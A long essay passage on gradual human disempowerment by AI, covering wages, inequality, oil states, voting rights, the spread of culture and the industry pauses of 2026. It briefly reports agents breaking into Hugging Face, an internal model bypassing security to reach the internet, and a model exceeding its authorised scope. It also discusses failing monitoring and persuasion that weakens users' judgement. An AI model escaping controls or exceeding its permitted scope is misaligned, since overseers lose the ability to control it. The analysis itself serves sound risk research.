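With 18 steps automated, the workers do the other two, and they make 50 products an hour with the help of 900 machines. Some machines stand idle, so an extra worker is worth ten times as much as before automation. Once machines can do the 19th step, the workers could make 100 products an hour, but that would take 1,900 machines, more than there are. About 45 of the workers therefore do steps that a machine could do, and competition pushes everyone's wage down to what a machine would earn for the same hour, even though one step still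 needs a human.

If the owners then bought another 1,000 machines, the single human step would hold production back again and wages would rise above their old peak. So wages depend on how fast machines learn new tasks compared with how fast owners build more machines. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek warns that wages may fall if automation goes too quickly, even if machines never learn to do everything.

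Korinek and Suh's model is less extreme than the workshop, where the machines earn nothing until wages collapse. They ran four scenarios. One continues the traditional pattern of automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do even the hardest task within 20 years, and wages grow slightly before they collapse. In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes 5 years and wages collapse after about 3. The last scenario, a "bout of automation", has a burst of rapid progress followed by a long tail of tasks that machines learn slowly or never. Wages collapse at first but later recover as owners accumulate more machines.

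After the collapse in the baseline scenario, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year, which doubles output about every four years. Wages then equal the return on a machine, so workers gain nothing from the growth unless they own assets.

The scenarios depend on their assumptions, above all on whether there is a hardest task, which nobody knows. The simulations also take the pace of automation as given, although most firms still use AI in only a few parts of their business. But they do show that wages would rise modestly at this stage whether they later collapse or keep growing. The 1.0 per cent rise in real hourly pay in American businesses over the year to the third quarter of 2026 therefore doesn't help distinguish between the two outcomes.

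### Would the owners stay in charge?

People who own machines would not need wages. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what would happen to wealth. They begin with Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, and that only a shock such as a large war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this growth.

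Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about inequality in the past but will probably be right about it in the future. Capital has depended on labor, as a hammer is useful only if someone swings it. So as owners accumulated capital, their returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. If machines can also swing the hammers, this limit disappears.

The dispute turns on the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily firms replace one with the other. In the standard model,

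capital's income ÷ labour's income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker and c is a constant. Suppose the two incomes start out equal and capital per worker grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and capital's part of income falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5 and capital's part rises to about 76 per cent. Piketty's spiral needs a σ above 1.

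The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put σ well below 1, which is why so many economists rejected Piketty's original argument. Trammell and Patel accept these estimates but say that AI will change σ. The workshop example shows why old data cannot settle this. While machines can do no more than 18 of the 20 steps, machines and workers need each other, and an economist would measure a low σ. Once machines can do all 20, they can replace workers without limit. An estimate made before then would be correct but useless as a forecast. A better warning sign might be whether machines have begun to build more machines without human help. Trammell discusses how to measure this in Forethought's podcast interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*.

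Several replies concentrate on whether the owners stay in control, which is a separate matter from how rich they become. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume both that AI dominates everything and that property law remains stable. He thinks a doomsday scenario is more likely than one in which a few people hoard capital. He also expects people to find new valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them, in which case the problem never arises. Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economists in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated, and that some are false or even absurd.

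*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that companies and governments that earn their income from AI would have little reason to invest in ordinary people, much as some governments with oil neglect their citizens' schools. This could happen even if the owners kept control of the AI, because they would no longer need everyone else.

One reader of the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that such a state would not last, because it seems to require AI progress to halt just when AI can do every job but is not yet dangerous. It also requires a handful of owners to keep AI systems of about equal strength. Even if the objection is right, a few decades of mass unemployment under a few owners would be bad, and what came next might be worse.

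People can try to bargain with or overthrow a small group of rulers, but not a process that nobody controls, so the two problems need different remedies. A global tax on capital, which Trammell and Patel consider necessary, would address the concentration of ownership among a few people but would do nothing about companies that no longer answer to any owner.

Thompson's point about property suggests that one could turn into the other. A retired teacher with shares in an automated company cannot make the company do anything. Her shares are worth something because judges and police officers would enforce her claim. If machines did the enforcing for a government that did not need her, she would be in the same position with the government as a redundant worker is with an employer. Passive owners like her depend on the state to keep serving them, so for most owners capital postpones the problem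 of being unneeded but does not solve it. A founder who gives direct orders to AI systems is safer, provided the systems obey.

### Oil and democracy

States that live on oil revenue are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether governments serve citizens they do not need. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, contrasts Norway, which became rich and stayed democratic, with the Congo, which has great mineral wealth and very poor citizens. One reader thought the comparison was poor evidence because the two countries differ in too many other ways, and did not think it had been proven that good institutions alone saved Norway. Political scientists have tried to get better evidence by comparing many countries.

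In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. This was true outside the Middle East too. Exporters of other minerals were also less democratic, but exporters of farm products were not. Ross found some support for each of three explanations. Governments with oil may buy off discontent with low taxes and generous spending, pay for stronger security forces, or never develop the educated industrial workforce that tends to demand a say in government.

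Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) made the Norway and Congo objection with statistics. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* they argued that comparing one country with another confuses the effect of oil with other differences between them, including how they were governed before they found oil. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using long historical series, some of which go back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian when they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in many of their tests countries became more democratic.

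Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long data series mix two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Andersen and Ross found that after this change, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

If they are right, oil does little political damage unless the government takes much of the income from it. The political effects of AI would then depend partly on how much of the profits governments take. A government that takes a small part of the profits of private AI companies resembles an oil state of the 1950s, while one that owns the companies or lives mainly on taxing them resembles an oil state of the 1980s. The finding concerns dictatorships that failed to democratise, so it gives much less reason to expect an established democracy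 to collapse because it has found a new source of revenue.

The oil states test only part of the premise, because oil removes a state's need for its citizens' taxes but not for their service. A ruler with oil still needs workers to run the wells, though they are often foreigners. The ruler also needs people willing to arrest protesters, and no ruler has yet been able to do without soldiers.

### Why elites shared the vote

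The other historical test is how people without power gained it. If rulers gave ordinary people the vote because they needed something from those people, that supports the premise, though needing people's taxes is different from fearing their anger.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the rich gave poorer people the vote mainly because they feared unrest. During unrest, the rich could promise to share their wealth, but nobody would believe they would keep the promise once calm returned. Extending the vote made the promise credible, because poorer people could then enforce it in quiet times.

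Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) tested this directly in Britain, using the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines between the parliamentary elections of 1830 and 1831. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and compared the election results. Places with more rioting nearby elected more politicians who favoured reform, and the new parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832. The labourers had no vote and gained none from the Act, but they influenced those who did vote by frightening them.

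Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) proposed a reason elites might extend the vote without being threatened. Politicians can win a small electorate by handing favours to particular voters, but this becomes expensive in a large one, so they offer public goods such as clean water instead. As British towns grew and needed sewers, some members of the elite may have wanted a wider vote for that reason. If so, a government might keep a broad electorate because it makes politics less corrupt, even if it doesn't need the voters' work.

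The evidence that elites granted the vote out of fear also suggests that it may not protect people later. Acemoglu and Robinson explain why the vote was worth having once the riots were over. But if machines took over policing and the elite could take the vote back without fearing riots, their reason for granting it would no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues expect an automated security apparatus to remove that fear, and say it could also predict unrest and stop it before it began.

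Pensioners are the best evidence on the other side. They do little paid work and rarely riot, yet their votes help to keep their pensions large. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security had helped to make old Americans politically active by giving them income, time and something to defend. Payments to people displaced by AI might likewise create a group of voters who defend them.

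The case of pensioners shows that a person can keep political power without being useful, but it does not show whether a whole population could. Pensioners once worked, and they are a minority in a country that still needs the majority. No pension system has had to survive in a country where almost nobody worked.

States serve people partly because they need them. Governments' need for their people and fear of them have both helped people win political rights, and oil money probably helps dictatorships last. But people have often kept their rights after the reason for granting them was gone, and nobody has tested what happens when a government needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers.

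### Ideas and their hosts

For culture, the premise is that ideas needed people to carry them, so an idea that ruined its communities had trouble outliving them. Kulveit and colleagues borrow biologists' distinction between a mutualist, which helps its host, and a parasite, which harms it. Recipes, crafts and money spread partly because communities that adopted them did well. Other ideas spread by exploiting fear or loneliness, but the communities they ruined tended to lose out to their neighbours.

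Cultures that kill their members or fail to replace them tend to die out. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, forbade sex and could only replace their members by conversion and adoption. They once numbered several thousand and are now almost extinct. The Peoples Temple did not spread further after its leader ordered a mass suicide at Jonestown in 1978 and more than 900 people died. But this limit is loose. Foot-binding lasted for centuries despite the injuries it caused, and an idea that destroys one community can survive by reaching another first.

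A little arithmetic shows what machines would change. Suppose each believer wins over 0.1 other people a year, and half of all believers give up the belief or die of it in that time. With nothing else to spread it, the belief shrinks by 40 per cent a year and soon disappears. Now suppose machines also persuade 10,000 new people a year, however few believers remain. The number of believers then settles where gains equal losses:

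believers = 10,000 ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 25,000

The belief can go on ruining 12,500 people a year as long as the machines keep working. Similarly, a germ that survives in animals or water does not need to keep its human victims alive.

The example also points to a gap in the argument, because somebody has to pay for the machines. If a company pays because the belief makes money, or a government pays because the belief is useful in a war, that organisation's budget now limits how far the belief can spread. An idea could escape human limits altogether only if the machines that spread it also earned enough to cover their own costs. The cultural premise therefore depends on the economic one more than Kulveit and colleagues say.

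Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of a personality called Sydney, which appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users published their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts went into the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. They admit that Sydney did little harm, and suggest that it may have persisted because machines reproduce it easily. But it spread mostly through human curiosity, as many stories always have, because people found it funny and alarming.

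### Persuasion, reliance and machine-written text

Researchers have begun to measure how far machines have entered culture, though none of the measurements tests the premise directly. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A cause with weak arguments may therefore be able to grow in a way it could not before, if it has good software. But people in everyday life hear from many sides at once, and each side can use the same software. Human organisers also chose what the systems argued for, so the experiments are stronger evidence that people who want influence have a new tool than that audiences have lost their own judgement.

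*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, looked at ordinary use instead. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on the 2025 paper. The researchers used software to search about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values, for example by sending a partner a message exactly as Claude had drafted it. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but at that rate a service with ten million conversations a day could still have several thousand of them daily.

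Users tended to rate these potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. That fits the worry that people will not object to what weakens their judgement, though some high ratings may reflect good advice. The classifiers could detect only the potential for harm, since nobody followed the users afterwards. The company was also studying its own product. The rate of such conversations had risen over time, which might mean that people had grown more dependent or only that different people had started using the chatbot.

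Estimates of how much online text AI has written vary with the method. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran an automatic detector on 65,000 English-language articles published since 2020. It estimated that the share of new articles written mostly by AI reached about half in late 2024 and then stopped rising. Detectors misjudge some individual articles, and the sample left out most of what people write online, including their messages and posts. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) did not judge single documents but estimated the AI-written fraction of a whole collection from how often certain words appeared in it. By late 2024, they put that fraction at roughly 18 per cent for complaints to an American consumer-finance regulator and up to 24 per cent for corporate press releases. Their method seems sounder, but they applied it to only a few narrow kinds of text.

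The premise depends more on who chooses what gets read than on who writes it. Graphite also found that search engines mostly returned articles by people, so machine-written articles may be numerous but little read, and articles no one reads don't affect anyone's beliefs. Better measures would be the share of people's reading time that goes to text an AI system both wrote and selected for them, and the share of text that machines read on behalf of people who never see it. I know of no sound estimate of either.

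Ideas have depended on people to hold and spread them, which has ruled out the very worst ones. Whether culture would still serve people without that dependence is untested, because people still choose most of what they read and set the goals of the machines that persuade them. A first test could compare two groups of readers over several years, one that lets an AI assistant pick all its news and one that picks its own, to see whether the beliefs that spread in the first group serve its members worse.

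## Can rivals agree to hold back? The record so far

Critch and his critics agree that a binding agreement to slow down would stop the production web. Critch called such a bargain the winning scenario, and Christiano thought that people who feared destructive competition should be discussing treaties. Both were writing in 2021, with little experience to draw on. AI companies and governments began to provide some in 2026, and the most informative cases come from two American competitors, Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT.

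### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote the policy containing that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). The company boards in Critch's production web story cancel their check-ins for much the same reason.

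The condition makes sense for one company, since a clear leader can stop for a while and still be first. But only one company can have a clear lead, so if every company adopted the same rule, at most one would pause, and in a close race none would.

By June Anthropic had also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger recalls calling this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. Yet the company held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to the same blogger, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost much of its lead of several months by doing so. The new policy still allowed this kind of restraint because Anthropic was ahead.

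The US government showed that it could make companies hold back models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had found similar capabilities in it. This supports Shulman's view that a powerful state can stop the companies under its authority. But the officials were reacting to what particular models could do, which tests can reveal, and no test of a single model would show that people were losing their influence over an economy.

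In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the whole industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* strongly endorsed the request and pointed out that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and had not asked anyone to slow down now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported growing agreement in the industry that progress might soon have to slow, and that no company could risk slowing down alone. People in the industry were now describing the bargaining failure in Critch's story as their own situation.

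### The pauses of August and September

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Within a week Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

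On 12 September Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. He was worried that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that a more capable version of the Hugging Face agents could do far more damage. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

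1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, with desks, badges and laptops.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies do not speed up while American ones slow down.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same that day, according to the Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs a third competitor, wrote that Amodei was right. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

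Anthropic and OpenAI promised only to let evaluators in, which does little to slow development. The second step would have slowed them more, and neither company could take it alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei admitting that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He suggested that Washington might waive antitrust rules. Critch had named antitrust law as an obstacle to this kind of agreement five years earlier.

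OpenAI paused again later that month, after an internal model bypassed its security and reached the internet without permission. *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (Business Standard) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating most of its most capable models and said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) adds that the company dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

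These cases are the strongest support for optimism that rivals can hold back. OpenAI gave up time and a product while its competitors carried on, and no treaty or law forced it to. Critch's control loop predicts that competition will pull such a company back into the race, but not how soon, and a pause of a few weeks is too short to test the prediction.

### What governments signed

US President Donald Trump opposed an AI slowdown, saying the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors (NDTV Profit, September 2026, *Robust Internal Control*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no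 court can enforce it.

The accord could still be useful, since auditors who learn how these companies work would be well placed to check compliance with a later agreement. But it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, which may be why Nvidia could sign. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Amodei and Altman's view that the industry should slow down, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The article also notes that Nvidia earns its money from AI infrastructure.

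A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel would help if a rogue system crossed a border, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow helps in a nuclear crisis. It would do little against a gradual loss of control in which neither government ever has an incident to report.

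Competition from China also limits how much the American companies can do by themselves. Amodei has put their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He hoped to gain a year or two, but losing even one full year would erase that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, which would slow Chinese companies without their consent. Under his plan, China would cooperate on pace while the United States restricted its access to the technology, and Chinese leaders may see little reason to accept.

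### A pause without an incident

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law to make such restraint compulsory. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main provisions: risk assessments before companies train or use advanced models internally, independent tests with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

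Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says that no safety incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the delay. A commenter on the post added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to safety work, which is also a sacrifice.

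Some question how much the delay amounts to. The blogger at Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The blogger accepts that something probably did move, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus mentioned the delay in October and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Smaller research runs also continue, and Amodei concedes in a note reported by UA.News that these will recover part of the lost time. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it has since held back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

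Other companies did not stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if he is not satisfied. If these releases win over Anthropic's customers, its decision in January will show whether it is willing to do that.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule in November. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. This is the closest real counterpart I know of to Critch's alignment check-in, because the company accepts slower progress to give people time to examine a system before it helps develop later ones. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would be much harder to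 absorb. Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November were only 48 days apart.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safeguards improve. They also want common standards, so that careful companies do not lose to careless ones. Their essay does not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

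### Would these pauses happen in a slow failure?

OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into another company, after a model had escaped its restrictions, and after a model had failed internal tests. Each time, a specific event showed what had gone wrong. The gradual stories have no such event, because people in them grow more comfortable as they lose influence. OpenAI's record shows that a company can respond to a clear failure, but it gives little indication of what companies would do without one.

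Anthropic's delay is better evidence because no incident set it off, but it was not a response to gradual harm. The company feared that its model would be stolen and that it would lose control of future ones. Only weeks before, the Hugging Face break-in had helped persuade Amodei to slow down.

Another difference is that these pauses and pledges mostly concern the training or release of powerful models, while Critch's boards need an agreement on how many decisions companies hand over to the models they already have. Companies could keep every promise made in 2026 and still replace their managers, lawyers and buyers with software already on sale. Slower progress would be valuable because it would give societies more time to notice this happening, but someone would still have to act.

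An agreement to hold back would also have to last. A commenter on Critch's post described a possible steady state, "safety via constant vigilance", in which people keep imperfect systems in check by limiting competition and maintaining good oversight. The commenter thought that Critch and Christiano might disagree mainly about whether this can work. Christiano's own failure story is a reason for caution, because the people in it monitor their machines successfully for a time before the monitoring fails.

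### How quickly someone would notice cheating

Rivals face the choice to hold back or race again every month, so a company that cheats can expect the others to stop holding back. The idea that no company can hold back alone misses this because it treats the race as a single decision. The invented payoffs used earlier for Kosoy's argument (3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 4 for racing alone) can show what difference this makes if the companies earn them every month.

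Suppose both promise to hold back, and each will race forever once it discovers that the other has cheated. A cheat gains 1 extra in each month before discovery and loses 2 in every month after it. If *d* is the chance that the competition still matters a month later, and discovery takes *n* months, cheating does not pay as long as

dⁿ ≥ 1/3

| Chance that the race continues for another month | Longest time cheating can stay hidden before it pays |
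|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 1 month |
| 0.3 | The promise fails even if discovery takes only one month |

With thousands of companies, as in the production web, it would be harder to find the cheater and punish only the guilty. But the example shows why the first step in Amodei's plan matters more than its small burden suggests, because evaluators inside a company shorten the time it can cheat undetected. OpenAI proposes to track capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki has admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparisons difficult. A limit measured differently at each company would leave plenty of room to cheat.

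The belief that AI will soon improve itself without human help can make an agreement both more desirable and harder to keep. People who hold it want a deal urgently, but they also have reason to think that whoever builds such an AI first will win for good, which lowers *d*.

The assumed payoffs may be too pessimistic. UA.News cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that slowing down is in the laboratories' interest because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, executives have a selfish reason to agree, so their pledges are weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices. That motive is also why a court might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal.

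### Nuclear weapons or climate change

Participants in the 2021 discussion cited the avoidance of nuclear war as a reason to hope for restraint on AI, and the slow response to climate change as a reason for pessimism.

The nuclear comparison fits the events of 2026 quite well. Restraint followed a frightening incident, just as the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty also shows how much such agreements depend on each side being able to check what the other is doing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. Anthropic did nearly the reverse when it delayed a training run, which outsiders cannot see, but kept releasing most of its products.

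Another hope voiced in 2021, that worsening incidents would keep anyone from deploying dangerous AI, has less support. The companies responded to the incidents of 2026, but their responses mostly lasted only weeks, and Anthropic and Google kept releasing new models that autumn. People may get used to each shock as it passes.

Climate change is the better comparison for a gradual loss of control, because the worst harm may be decades away. The White House accord also resembles the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which each country chooses its own target and nobody can force it to comply.

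Some environmental treaties have worked, however. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a slow harm that nobody could see without instruments. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Frontier AI also has few producers, and governments can restrict trade in chips. It is harder to say whether human control is a good enough substitute for full automation, which depends on how much growth countries would give up to keep it. Scientists had also reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two years before the treaty, so even this success followed something like a warning shot.

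### What would change the balance

Congress may provide the next test. US legislation has largely stalled (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders support a bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei by banning superintelligent AI. A law would bind every company in the country and avoid the antitrust problem, though the White House may resist it.

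A law also needs someone to enforce it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about every remedy that relies on the state.

| What to watch | Would suggest that rivals cannot hold back | Would suggest that they can |
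|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | It ends in January because competitors have pulled ahead, with the security work unfinished. | Anthropic extends it while competitors go on training. |
| The wait before a new model helps to build the next | Companies shorten it, or label more and more work as safety research. | Congress makes it compulsory and every leading company obeys. |
| The next serious incident | The company responsible pauses for less time than OpenAI did. | Companies that had no part in it pause too. |
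| The United States and China | Each cites the other's progress as a reason to speed up. | Each lets the other check its largest training runs. |
| Ordinary companies | They drop human approval one after another until an accident happens. | An industry agrees to keep people in its main decisions before any accident. |

The last row matters most for the gradual stories, and it is the hardest to fill in. Banks or hospitals that agreed with each other to keep human approval might face the same antitrust questions as AI laboratories, and the waivers Amodei suggested would cover only AI companies.

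## How the essays were received and what research followed

For several years, Critch's stories had few readers beyond the researchers he wrote them for. "Gradual Disempowerment", published in 2025, reached economists, newspaper readers and a large machine-learning conference. Readers of both have argued more about how much work the danger deserves, and which part of it to work on, than about whether it is possible.

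### The 2021 post among its first readers

The editors of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish their ideas, soon recommended Critch's post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The editor who announced this highlighted the passage on high-reliability organisations and hoped someone would write more about them. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, posted on the forum in August 2022, links to Critch's post. More than a hundred other posts and comments also link to it, the latest from June 2026.

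On 14 April 2021, two weeks after Critch published, Shah summarised the stories in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of AI safety research. In *AI alignment reading group*, Turner invited a group at Oregon State University to discuss them over a video call one Friday. The reviewer who doubted that companies are as efficient as Critch supposed still had every person they mentored study the post. This reviewer thought Eric Drexler had already had the main insight when he described advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent, but that his work was so hard to read that almost nobody had noticed. The commenter who called the post a distraction from problems of agency was replying to this review.

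In early 2023, 238 of the forum's users voted on the best posts of 2021. Critch's post came 20th of the 149 that reached the final list, and Christiano's failure story came 18th (*Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 2023). Both won $400 (*Prizes for the 2021 Review*, 2023). The vote measured how much a general readership valued the posts, and a reader could vote for Critch's without thinking the production web likely.

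### Surveys and classifications

A survey published in June 2021 gives a better idea of what specialists thought likely, though it was sent out in August 2020, seven months before Critch published his stories. It went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The organisers asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause.

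| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. |
| Influence-seeking systems | Many systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically. |
| Easily measured goals | Many systems pursue what is easy to measure, and people lose some influence over the future. |
| War | AI makes a human war much worse. |
| Misuse | Someone uses AI deliberately to cause the catastrophe. |

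The median answer for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. But every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, and the typical respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

In the survey, the production web would have fallen partly under "easily measured goals" and partly under "other". Some respondents described their other scenarios in comments, and most of these had no public write-up at the time. The organisers argued for exploring more scenarios in detail, noting that readers seemed to appreciate the stories Critch and Christiano had published in the meantime. The survey shows that specialists were unsure which catastrophe to fear most, but it had no separate category for the production web, so its results don't show how many feared that scenario.

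In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), researchers at Google DeepMind took a narrower approach, collecting accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe and judging each by how much it would help them choose alignment projects. Much of the review concerns systems that seek power their makers never meant them to have, whereas in Critch's stories the harm comes from many systems interacting. The reviewers asked why people in Christiano's influence-seeking scenario would not regulate the most important infrastructure, for example by keeping military decisions in human hands. The same question applies to the production web, and Critch tries to answer it in version 1c, which includes competing governments.

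The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split his argument into six claims and multiplied their probabilities to reach a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers liked that separate claims let people find exactly where they disagree. They added that the method may also push the total down, because people rarely give any claim a probability near 100 per cent, even when they should. Kulveit and colleagues also make six claims but attach no probabilities to them, so nobody can compare the risk they describe with Carlsmith's figure.

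Critch and Stuart Russell offered a classification of their own in *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (2023). They sorted risks by who is accountable: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one group, and whether they mean to cause it. This gives six types:

- diffusion of responsibility, where no one is uniquely accountable
- AI with a bigger impact than its makers expected
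- AI with a worse impact than its makers expected
- wilful indifference, where makers know of a harm and carry on
- use as a weapon by criminals
- use as a weapon by states

The production web appears under diffusion of responsibility. This classification avoids the dispute with Kosoy and Christiano over whether its companies are "aligned", because the category depends on who is answerable, not on the software's goals. The boundary with wilful indifference is less clear. A board that cancels its check-ins after its automated chief executive warned it of the consequences knows something about the harm, and an outsider might reasonably blame it.

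### Critch turns to healthcare

By October 2024 Critch was much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15 per cent. That estimate takes in every route to extinction, so it is not directly comparable with the 10 per cent he gave in 2021, which was a lower limit for one type of scenario.

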